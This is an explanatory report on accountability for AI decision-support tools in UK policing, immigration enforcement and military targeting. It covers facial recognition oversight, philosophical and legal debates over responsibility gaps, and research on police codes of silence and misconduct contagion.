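# Accountability for AI systems used in policing, enforcement and military targeting

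## What accountability means when software helps decide on arrests and strikes

Police forces, immigration authorities and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest whom to stop, arrest, investigate or strike. In most cases a person still makes the formal decision, and the software, known as a decision-support system, sorts, ranks or recommends. Accountability requires someone to explain the decision afterwards to a body that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Much of the recent evidence comes from England and Wales, where inspectors, regulators and academics have examined police AI since 2025.

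The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes the usual procedure for facial recognition searches in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If a doorbell camera films a burglar's face, the investigating officer sends the image to a specially trained operator, who compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police call this retrospective facial recognition because it starts from stored footage. The software turns each face into a numerical template and scores how closely two templates resemble each other, as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) explains, and the operator receives a list of the most similar faces. If the operator thinks one of them shows the burglar, the investigating officer receives a name and decides what to do with it. The name alone should not lead to an arrest. Under the rules in the government's *Summary*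 (2025) of tests on the system, a match is intelligence rather than evidence, and the officer must find something else that supports it.

Others besides these two affect the outcome. Cognitec, the vendor, built the algorithm, and the Home Office bought it. The police chose the threshold, the similarity score below which the software discards a face. Lowering it finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more wrong matches. The officer has a supervisor, and the force has a chief constable. A military chain is similar. A company supplies the software, an analyst operates it and passes on a target, and a commander approves the strike.

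When the police arrest the wrong person after a software match, the vendor can point to the match threshold that the police chose. The operator can say that the match was only a lead, and the officer can say that a trained operator had confirmed it. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, where harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

### Bovens's definition

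*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines "accountability" narrowly to counter the habit of using the word for almost anything good about government. In his definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

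Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still win redress for people, and because bad publicity can ruin a career without any formal penalty.

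The burglary case has at least two actors in this sense. The officer has to justify the arrest, and the force has to justify its policy, its training and the threshold. The software is part of the conduct they must explain.

Suppose the system also logs each search automatically, but nobody reads the log. The force has preserved the material for an explanation, but no forum has asked a question or reached a judgement. For Bovens, transparency helps a forum do its work, but publishing records does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them. National rules require police forces to audit 1% of their face-search records, but 22 forces submitted an incomplete return or none, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

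In other cases a forum does reach a judgement, but little follows. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, found in 2024 that the database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* recounts that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, told chief constables about a higher threshold in November 2024, then lowered it again the same month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces had complained that the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The organisations being judged could thus undo the consequence themselves.

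The duty to inform was not met either. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias about a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

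Sometimes the forum barely exists. Avon and Somerset Police have an ethics group to review their AI systems, but Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, a commentary for the campaign group Liberty, reports that a 2023 records request turned up no meetings. The recorded explanation was that no model had raised potential ethical issues. The force and Bristol City Council had built models that gave risk scores to adults and children, and withdrew two after years of use because the scores were inaccurate.

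### The systems in use

Live facial recognition works in the opposite order to the burglary search. A camera on a van or lamp post scans the face of everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police or courts want to find. When a face scores above the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert, compare the two images and decide whether to approach. In a third variant, operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone who cannot or will not give a name and checks the picture on a phone.

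Crime-prediction tools score people or places. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that the Home Office has announced an interactive map, due by 2030, to predict where theft, knife crime and other offences will happen. These scores are hard to review because a high one may influence many small decisions without fully explaining any of them.

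Gunshot-detection systems use microphones around a district to detect sounds that resemble gunfire, estimate their source and alert the police. Number-plate networks read the plates of passing cars, check them against lists of wanted vehicles and store the sightings so that officers can later trace where a car has been. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a study of British criminal justice, names both as technologies covered by its general principles. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* notes that critics of the camera company Flock in the United States object to misuse by police officers as well as to what the system can do.

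Police can also use generative AI, which produces new text or images, to draft reports from body-camera recordings, draft witness statements or summarise evidence. Evdoxia Taka, a researcher at the University of Glasgow, told Statewatch that such a tool could add content to a witness statement, make a weak case look stronger and so lead to a charge. This kind of error is harder to find than a bad face match because it is in the file that a reviewer would consult. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced that up to 10 forces would pilot AI that triages and summarises digital evidence, with all forces to follow in 2027.

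Immigration authorities have begun to use the same cameras as the police. British policy requires a senior official to authorise each deployment in writing and a human operator to review each alert, according to Legit.ng's *UK Issues 1 Tougher Visa Rule for Foreigners Living In Country* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead recorded 10,264 faces and two alerts. The Home Office both writes the policy and runs the cameras, through its Immigration Enforcement command.

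Military decision-support systems, such as the US military's Maven, help people choose and find targets. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that such software can describe a situation, forecast what will happen and recommend an action. Soldiers often call the steps from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. In the identification phase, software may nominate a person whose pattern of behaviour correlates with that of people already under suspicion. In the attack phase, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given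 place.

### Software that recommends and software that acts

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An investigator looking into the weapon's mistake therefore mainly needs to know who activated it, where, and within what limits. When a decision-support system made the mistake, the main questions are what the user saw and whether the user had the time and information to reject it.

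A product's name is not enough to tell whether a person or the software makes the decision. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. An investigator would have to establish which mode the system was in when it fired.

A system that only recommends still strongly influences the result. When it ranks targets, it affects which ones an analyst looks at. Blanchard and Bruun also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which can lead the user to passively approve what the system recommends.

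The same doubt applies to the police. The government says the algorithm behind the Police National Database makes no decisions, and formally this is correct. In practice, it depends on how much checking the operator and the officer do. *AI in policing* (2026), Northumbria University's mapping of police AI, found that the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to review an output, often exists in name only. It adds that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right. London's Metropolitan Police may be approaching that point with live facial recognition. According to POST, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so an officer has little reason to doubt the next one.

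Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told the New Statesman that any officer can go through the motions of signing off a match. He founded a unit of officers who identify faces by eye, so he has a stake in the comparison, but his complaint agrees with what the Northumbria researchers heard in their interviews.

### Investigation, review and audit

Three kinds of inquiry can follow a bad arrest or strike, or look for problems before one happens.

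| | Who runs it | What it can compel | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal investigation | The force or command whose conduct is in question | Answers and records from its own staff | Discipline, retraining, withdrawal of a tool |
| External review | An inspectorate, complaints body, regulator or court | Anything from a written reply to sworn testimony, depending on the law | Anything from recommendations to binding orders |
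| Audit | The force itself or an outside body | The records that the audit plan covers | Usually recommendations |

An internal investigation has the best access and the quickest remedies, but its investigators work for the organisation that chose the software. Outside bodies avoid that conflict, but many of them have little power. HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), the police inspectorate, made 16 recommendations on retrospective facial recognition in November 2026, listed in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. It can oblige the National Crime Agency to respond, but not to comply. *NCA Response to His Majesty's Inspectorate of Policing* (2026), which the agency wrote after an earlier inspection, sets out its legal duty to publish a response within 56 days and explain any recommendation it does not intend to follow.

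Bovens would still count this as accountability if someone else can impose the consequences. He notes that ombudsmen and audit offices usually leave enforcement to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. This is slow and works only if parliament takes an interest. Courts can act more directly. For example, a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling led police forces to change their rules on live facial recognition.

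An audit follows a plan and, unlike an investigation, doesn't need a complaint to start, so it can catch errors that no victim knows about. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* (2026) summarises audits that the regulator carried out at five police forces with their consent. Its staff read policies, interviewed people, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

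The British government now proposes a stronger outside body to oversee police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the body would have the power to pause deployments, but IBTimes UK reports that it could take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. If the body has to go to court first, it cannot stop a deployment the same day.

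### The present scale

The Northumbria researchers published their map of AI in the criminal justice system of England and Wales in June 2026. It covers 70 tools, of which 27 are live and around 34 are in trials or pilots. Statewatch, working from the same map, counts 27 tools in trials and lists more than a dozen others under "experiments" or unknown uses, so the boundary between testing and use is unclear. Commercial vendors supply 52% of the tools, and about 40% of the tools use generative AI for at least one task.

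Face searches are the best-documented use. POST reports 252,798 retrospective searches for 2024, and the inspectorate later put the figure at more than 300,000 a year. At that rate, a 1% audit would cover about 3,000 searches, and nobody would check the other 297,000 unless something went wrong. A review published by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches produced no potential match.

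Live facial recognition cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024. Thirteen of the 43 forces used them in March 2026, and by July the home secretary put the number at around 18, as Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports. The Metropolitan Police credits its cameras with more than 3,000 arrests in two years. Yields elsewhere are far lower; Hampshire's force, for example, scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from the technology, so these arrest figures come from the forces themselves.

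Nobody had a full list of police AI tools before the Northumbria map, and the map itself may miss some. PoliceAI, a national centre the government launched in June 2026, promised a public register with a first version in the autumn, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). Statewatch expects gaps in the register. The government plans to apply the exemptions in freedom of information law, which protect commercial interests and national security, among other things. It "expects" chief constables to fill in the register but has not yet made this compulsory.

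## Arguments over who is responsible for a wrong decision

Suppose an army uses software that compares faces in drone footage with photographs of wanted militants. Late in a twelve-hour night shift, the software matches a man in a courtyard to a militia leader. The operator has already reviewed more than a hundred matches. She looks at the two pictures for eight seconds and approves the match. Her commander orders a strike, which kills an electrician who had no link to the militia. The software retrains itself every week on the matches operators approve, so the vendor never tested the version she was using. The commander had set a target of 150 reviews per shift and had received two reports of wrong matches that month.

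The case is fictional, but eight seconds is not far from what journalists have reported. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scores Palestinians on how closely they resemble known militants. According to these reports, analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each person it had marked, and mainly checked that the target was male.

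Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who should answer for a death like the electrician's. Some think that nobody would deserve the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the operator of a machine is ordinarily responsible for what it does, provided it works as the manual describes. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manual gives the operator control by telling her what to expect. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records which terrain was easy to cross and one day drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer's algorithm was sound. The vehicle chose its route based on experience it had gathered on Mars. If it runs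 on a neural network, nobody could have inspected what it had learned beforehand, because such networks store their learning in the strengths of many connections.

Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and considered who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they cannot predict everything it will learn. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will stray, but this comparison weakens as the weapon chooses more of its own targets. The machine itself is a poor candidate because punishment is supposed to make the offender suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering.

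Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A system that learns in use can do things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. The system cannot deserve blame itself, because nobody can punish it in a meaningful sense.
4. Such a system can therefore cause a harm for which nobody deserves blame.

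Sparrow added the moral premise that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, because the dead deserve that respect and their relatives are entitled to an explanation. He accepted that accidents happen in any war. He concluded that armies should not use a weapon if it typically leaves nobody to answer for the people it kills.

The argument less clearly covers software that only recommends. Sparrow expected human approval to avoid the problem for some time, until faster combat pushed people out of the decision. Yet he also described a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but has no time to check the label. The operator in the night shift is in much the same position. Matthias also discussed human checking, for software that diagnoses lung cancer, but set it aside because clinics would use the software precisely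 where they had no expert. The army does have a trained person at the screen, but gives her very little time.

If Matthias's argument applies, the electrician's death is like an accident that is no one's fault, and society shares the loss. Under Sparrow's argument, the army would have to stop using the software if such deaths were typical of it.

### Blame without control

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that automation will cause more harms for which people want retribution but nobody deserves punishment. He called this mismatch the retribution gap. Compensating the electrician's family would not close such a gap, and Danaher worried that the public or the authorities would find a scapegoat. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats his argument and Sparrow's as versions of the objection that military robots would leave no appropriate person to punish. Sparrow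 had already raised the same concern about scapegoats, warning that blaming the officer who ordered the weapon's use would sometimes mean blaming someone for actions they had no control over (quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017).

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, describes research on aviation which found that responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo sees the same tendency in some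 accidents with self-driving cars.

The operator on the night shift is easy to blame because her name is on the approval and the system can show how briefly she looked. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* warns that militaries can hold the wrong person in the chain responsible. It adds that responsibility may be harder to divide when a person and a machine decide together than when someone launches a fully autonomous weapon. To take Elish seriously, investigators would have to find out whether the operator could have asked for a second opinion or marked the match as uncertain, and whether missing the target of 150 would have counted against her. The answers might or might not excuse her, since an operator who never used a working "unsure" button has a weaker excuse than one who had to choose between yes and no.

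### The people who chose to use the system

A common reply to Sparrow is that whoever decided to deploy the system should answer for that choice. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, develop this reply through a comparison with child soldiers. A child with a rifle may not be fully responsible for shooting people, but the adults who armed him are, because they gave a deadly task to someone who was not competent to do it. Simpson and Müller think those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are likewise responsible for its unjust killings, and that they will usually include senior officers and politicians.

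This reply is strong in the electrician's case. The commander only had to foresee that an exhausted operator with a few seconds for each picture would let some wrong matches through, and he had two reports that wrong matches were happening. He could not have foreseen that the software would confuse this particular man with the militia leader, but he did not need to. The second premise of the gap argument is plausible for single outputs but much less so for whole classes of error.

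Simpson and Müller concede a smaller gap, which they call a blameworthiness gap. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions, which are its tolerance level. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is, because building for such floods would have been a poor use of resources. Medicines are harder to judge, because a regulator can't tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug is performing acceptably, and needs to know how many people took it and how many hallucinated. Simpson and Müller think the maker of a drug with a known, tolerable rate of side effects is still responsible for selling it but does not deserve blame for each case.

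Matching software is more like the drug than the bridge, because one wrong match proves little about the system. Someone would have to count the errors across all its uses and compare them with a limit. Simpson and Müller argue that governments are responsible for setting such limits and testing against them. If the army had no limit and kept no count, it could not claim that the electrician's death was a tolerable error.

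Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does. They call this a "blank check". A general would accept responsibility for the matching software before its first use and answer for the electrician's death even if he had played no other part in it. The family and the public would at least know whom to question. But punishing the general would probably be unfair, since the promise is only needed when he did nothing else wrong.

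### Human mistakes that already go unpunished

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects on different grounds, arguing in the *Harvard National Security Journal* (2023) that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. That existing gap is large, because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, or sometimes recklessness. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the belief is grossly negligent. Nor does a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral after mistaking them for fighters. Such mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

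The night-shift operator honestly believed she was looking at a militia leader. On Heller's account, she committed no war crime, and the result would be the same if she had compared the photographs without software.

Heller also doubts that involving many people makes it harder to hold someone responsible. It may make it easier, because a prosecutor needs only one person with a guilty state of mind. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it may not have known of this flaw, but if the programmer did, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Earlier errors also matter because someone who keeps using a system after it has made mistakes cannot easily plead ignorance. In the electrician's case, the two reports went to the commander, so a prosecutor would start with what the commander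 knew. Two wrong matches among twenty might be enough to show a guilty state of mind, but two among thousands probably would not.

Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm and partly to governments' unwillingness to deal with unintended harm. Targeting also involves many people, who can shift the blame much as they can after a wrongful arrest, and Bo expects AI to add more layers of decision-making. She also thinks that comparing soldiers with machines ignores the fact that militaries mostly use AI in combination with people, and she points out that militaries publish too little about human error for a fair comparison. When she wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

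Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), likewise reject the side-by-side comparison as unproductive. Heller insists on it in his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He puts the burden on the state to show that a weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do in the same kind of combat. He agrees that automation bias is a reasonable worry when a system's recommendations are inaccurate, but notes that people also ignore accurate ones. He does not return to accountability in the rejoinder, so he leaves Bo's main point unanswered. An existing accountability gap might be a reason to investigate human mistakes better.

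Heller's argument works reasonably well against a ban that rests on accountability alone. It is less reassuring about software that speeds up targeting, because more strikes at the same error rate mean more errors. Scharf and Bazzy cite reporting that Gospel, another Israeli system, increased the number of targets produced from tens a year to hundreds a day. If the number of strikes rises tenfold and honest mistakes stay as common per strike, the number of deaths for which nobody can be prosecuted also rises tenfold.

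Heller would therefore require the army to show with figures that its operators do no worse with the software than without it. Bo asks more of lawmakers and courts. She expects criminal law to shift towards failures of supervision and foreseeable risks, which would make the commander's quota relevant to the case.

### Command responsibility and negligence

Command responsibility makes military leaders criminally liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, it applies to commanders who had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes and who knew or "should have known" about them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than the intent or knowledge that the court usually requires. For civilian superiors, such as managers at a defence contractor, the prosecutor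 must show that they knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The prosecutor does not always have to name the soldier who committed the crime. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's ruling in the case of Naser Orić that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

Command responsibility probably does not at present cover the commander on the night shift, even though he should have known that his quota would lead to errors. Under that doctrine, a commander can be guilty through negligence only if his subordinates committed a crime, and the operator's honest mistake was not one.

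Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the rule by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders have a duty to train their soldiers, stop violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean testing it and correcting its errors, and stopping violations would mean monitoring it and being able to switch it off. Discipline would fall on the people behind the system instead. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, operators and procurement officers as commanders of a kind. In the electrician's case, the commander would have to justify the quota and his inaction after the two reports. The vendor's engineers would have to explain why they let the software learn from hurried approvals.

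This would put the right questions to the right people, but a judge who accepted the idea of a digital subordinate would still have to explain what crime it had committed. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI is incapable of intent.

Their second proposal relies on accessory liability, which covers people who contribute to a crime without carrying it out. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped arm the attackers and knew they were likely to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and those who knowingly deploy a dangerous system as its accessories. The comparison is imperfect because Katanga's fighters shared a criminal purpose, whereas the operator and her commander were trying to hit a lawful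 target. It would fit better if the commander had known the software regularly picked out civilians and had kept using it anyway.

Scharf and Bazzy also differ from Heller on the operator's liability. They suggest it may depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on the software, whereas for Heller an honest belief is a defence even when it is unreasonable. An operator who approved a strike after eight seconds might well fail Scharf and Bazzy's test but still have a defence under Heller's.

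Carelessness can have other consequences even when there is no war crime. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. If a police force had arrested the electrician on the same match, the law of war would not apply, and his remedies would be complaints, disciplinary proceedings and civil claims.

### State responsibility and war torts

States can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty of a crime. What soldiers do in their official role counts as the conduct of the state. According to *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022), the state is always responsible for the effects of autonomous weapons, because a commander has to authorise their use in accordance with the law. The article proposes treating future systems that can change their own rules of operation as agents of the state.

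A claim over the electrician's death would therefore not have to divide the fault among the operator, the commander and the vendor, but it would still have to show that the state broke a rule. If the army took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, the strike may have been lawful, in which case the state would owe nothing. The quota and the twelve-hour shifts would be evidence that the army had not taken those precautions. Finding a forum would also be a problem, because the family usually cannot bring such a claim itself and needs a government to do it.

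In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon is criminally liable only if they intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and went ahead anyway. She proposes a war torts regime, under which the state would pay for serious violations without anyone having to prove intent or carelessness. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied by compensation. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which caused many accidents and led to modern tort law.

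The 2016 proposal might not cover the electrician's death, because it concerns autonomous weapons and the operator gave approval. In a 2022 article with the same main title, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts of war. This version would cover the electrician's death and require the state to pay his family, but it would require nothing of the operator.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for war crimes because a criminal conviction is a moral judgement. This objection does not apply to Crootof's war torts, which involve no convictions. Scharf and Bazzy's other objection, that governments are reluctant to sign new treaties restricting their armed forces, does apply. Existing civil law would be hard to use instead. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's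 International Human Rights Clinic, describes significant hurdles to holding individuals liable for fully autonomous weapons under civil as well as criminal law.

If the payments were large enough, the army would have a reason to shorten its shifts and lower its quota, though a rich army might treat them as a running cost. Because compensation wouldn't require proof of fault, the army could also pay the family without an investigation, and the family might never learn about the quota or the two earlier reports.

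## How loyalty protects wrongdoing in human police and armies

The electrician's family might learn about the quota if somebody in the unit talked. Suppose another analyst on the night shift noticed that the operator was approving matches almost without looking. He might say nothing because she is his friend and because they may have to rely on each other in danger. He might also fear that the rest of the shift would turn on him, or that he would lose a promotion or his pension for making trouble. If they both worked for a police force, a union contract might shield her from discipline even after he spoke up. The commander who received his complaint would have the command's reputation to think about, as well as his own.

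All of this can contribute to impunity, in which people who hold power regularly face no consequences for wrongdoing. Researchers have measured some of these influences far better than others, and mostly in American police forces.

### The code of silence

Police officers and researchers describe a code of silence, a norm against reporting fellow officers' misconduct. In *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority*, Weisburd, Greenspan and colleagues (2000) surveyed a random sample of American officers about it by telephone. Of the 121 departments they approached, 113 took part, and 925 officers completed the survey. The overall response rate was 81.5%, so the answers probably give a fair picture of local police at the time.

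More than 80% of the officers surveyed rejected the idea that the code of silence is essential to the trust that good policing needs. Yet 67.4% said that an officer who reported misconduct was likely to get a "cold shoulder" from colleagues, and 52.4% said it was not unusual for officers to turn a blind eye to misconduct. About a quarter thought whistleblowing was not worth it. If the officers answered honestly, fear of being shunned keeps more of them quiet than belief in the code does. But some may have been less candid about their own views than about their colleagues' behavior.

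Weisburd and colleagues also report that 61% of officers said their colleagues do not always report even serious crimes involving abuse of authority. The officers were disagreeing with a statement that police "always" report such crimes. Anyone who knew of a single exception should have disagreed, so the figure does not measure how often officers stay silent.

Among supervisors, 7.6% called the code essential, compared with 20.7% of other officers. Across all ranks, nearly 79% of officers thought internal affairs units were effective, but only 38% thought citizen review boards were. Almost 70% of Black officers called the boards effective, compared with a third of white officers.

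Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues (2000), in *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, gave 3,235 officers in 30 agencies 11 short fictional cases and asked how serious each was, what discipline should follow and whether they would report the officer involved. Most said they would report a colleague who took a bribe, stole a watch from a burgled jewellery shop or punched a car thief who was already under control. Most would not report one who accepted free meals, or one who found a drunk fellow officer in a crashed car and quietly drove him home.

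Officers' willingness to report misconduct varied widely between the agencies. In one large city force with a national reputation for integrity, officers said they would report seven of the 11 cases. In another, which had a long history of scandal, a majority would not report any of the cases, even the theft. Officers in both forces ranked the cases in much the same order, but those in the second expected milder punishment. Both groups do the same dangerous work and depend on their partners, so danger alone cannot explain the silence, and how a force is run probably matters too.

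These agencies were not a representative sample, and some others refused to take part. The officers were also predicting what they would do, which is easier than reporting a friend. In every case except the beating, the officer's motive was personal gain, so the survey can't show whether officers would report a colleague who arrested someone based only on a facial recognition match.

### Whether misconduct spreads between colleagues

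If officers see colleagues get away with misconduct, they may conclude that the risk is low and do the same. Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues (2019), in *Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force*, looked for this pattern in complaints against about 8,600 Chicago officers between 2007 and 2015. They linked two officers whenever the same complaint named both. For each officer, they calculated the share of these co-accused colleagues who already had a use-of-force complaint, and checked whether a higher share predicted a later force complaint against the officer.

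Officers with greater exposure were more likely to receive a later force complaint. The hazard ratio was 1.66, where 1 would mean that exposure made no difference. An officer with the average exposure, 39% of co-accused colleagues, was 26% more likely to receive a later force complaint than an officer with none. The 359 officers with five or more force complaints made up 4% of the sample but accounted for 29% of its force complaints.

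This network leaves out every colleague who had no complaints, including those who might have been a good influence. Officers who patrol the same rough streets may also collect complaints together without influencing each other. The result held when Ouellet and colleagues accounted for crime and poverty where the incidents happened, but they had no record of the officers' regular assignments. They also did not know the outcome of most complaints.

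A London study came closer to showing cause and effect by following people as they changed jobs within the Metropolitan Police. The behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart used records on 35,000 officers and staff from 2011 to 2014, according to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion*. When someone with a history of misconduct joined a group, allegations against the other members tended to rise. A 10% increase in the share of an officer's peers with such a history raised the officer's own risk of an allegation over the next three months by nearly 8%. Allegations are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because supervisors may watch a group more closely once a known offender has joined it.

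Simpson and Kirk, in *Is police misconduct contagious?*, found no such effect in Dallas. They used 1,165,136 emergency calls to identify which officers had worked together, so their network covered routine contact as well as joint misconduct. Answering calls together may be a weaker tie than belonging to the same team, which could explain the difference from London. The effect may also vary between police forces.

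Even where misconduct does spread, it may spread for reasons other than silence. An officer may learn from a colleague how to use force, or may learn that nobody gets punished for it, and the complaint records would look the same in either case.

### Careers, pensions and union protection

A police career gives officers a lot to lose, so an officer who has done something wrong has more reason to hide it, and a witness has more reason not to make enemies. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that higher pay also deters law enforcers from misconduct, because they have more to lose if they are caught. Complaint records do not show why a witness kept quiet, so the evidence that witnesses stay silent to protect their careers is weaker than the evidence that colleagues shun officers who report misconduct.

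Union protection is easier to study because the law on it sometimes changes. In January 2003 the Florida Supreme Court gave sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively, which city police officers in the state already had. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) treated the ruling as a natural experiment. It compared the change in violent incidents at sheriffs' offices after the ruling with the change at police departments over the same years, so anything that affected both equally, such as a statewide rise in crime, would cancel out. The incidents came from a state database of officer misconduct for 1996 to 2015, and a local agency had already upheld most of them.

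The estimated coefficient was about 0.34 on a logarithmic scale, or a rise of 40% (e^0.34 ≈ 1.40). The absolute increase was small. The average sheriff's office, with 210 officers, went from about 0.5 violent incidents a year to 0.7, or one more every five years. Before the ruling, the two kinds of agency had followed similar trends.

Unions might also have made sheriffs record incidents they used to settle informally. Dharmapala and colleagues doubt this because incidents also rose at offices that never signed a union contract, though that increase was smaller and only borderline significant. They suggest that deputies there benefited from the mere possibility of a union. In the published version (2022), they add that the result holds for officers hired before the ruling, which points to weaker deterrence rather than a change in who was hired.

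The economist Felipe Goncalves, using similar Florida data, compared agencies whose officers voted for a union with agencies whose officers voted against one. He found no significant effect on misconduct and could rule out an increase of more than about 10% to 20%. Both findings could be true if the right to bargain changes how sheriffs treat deputies even where no union forms, but that would make it harder to isolate the effect of a union contract.

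The Florida study also does not identify which protections matter. State law already allowed accused officers to see witness statements, location data and recordings before investigators interviewed them. This helps innocent officers answer false accusations but also helps guilty ones fit a story to the evidence.

### Armies that investigate themselves

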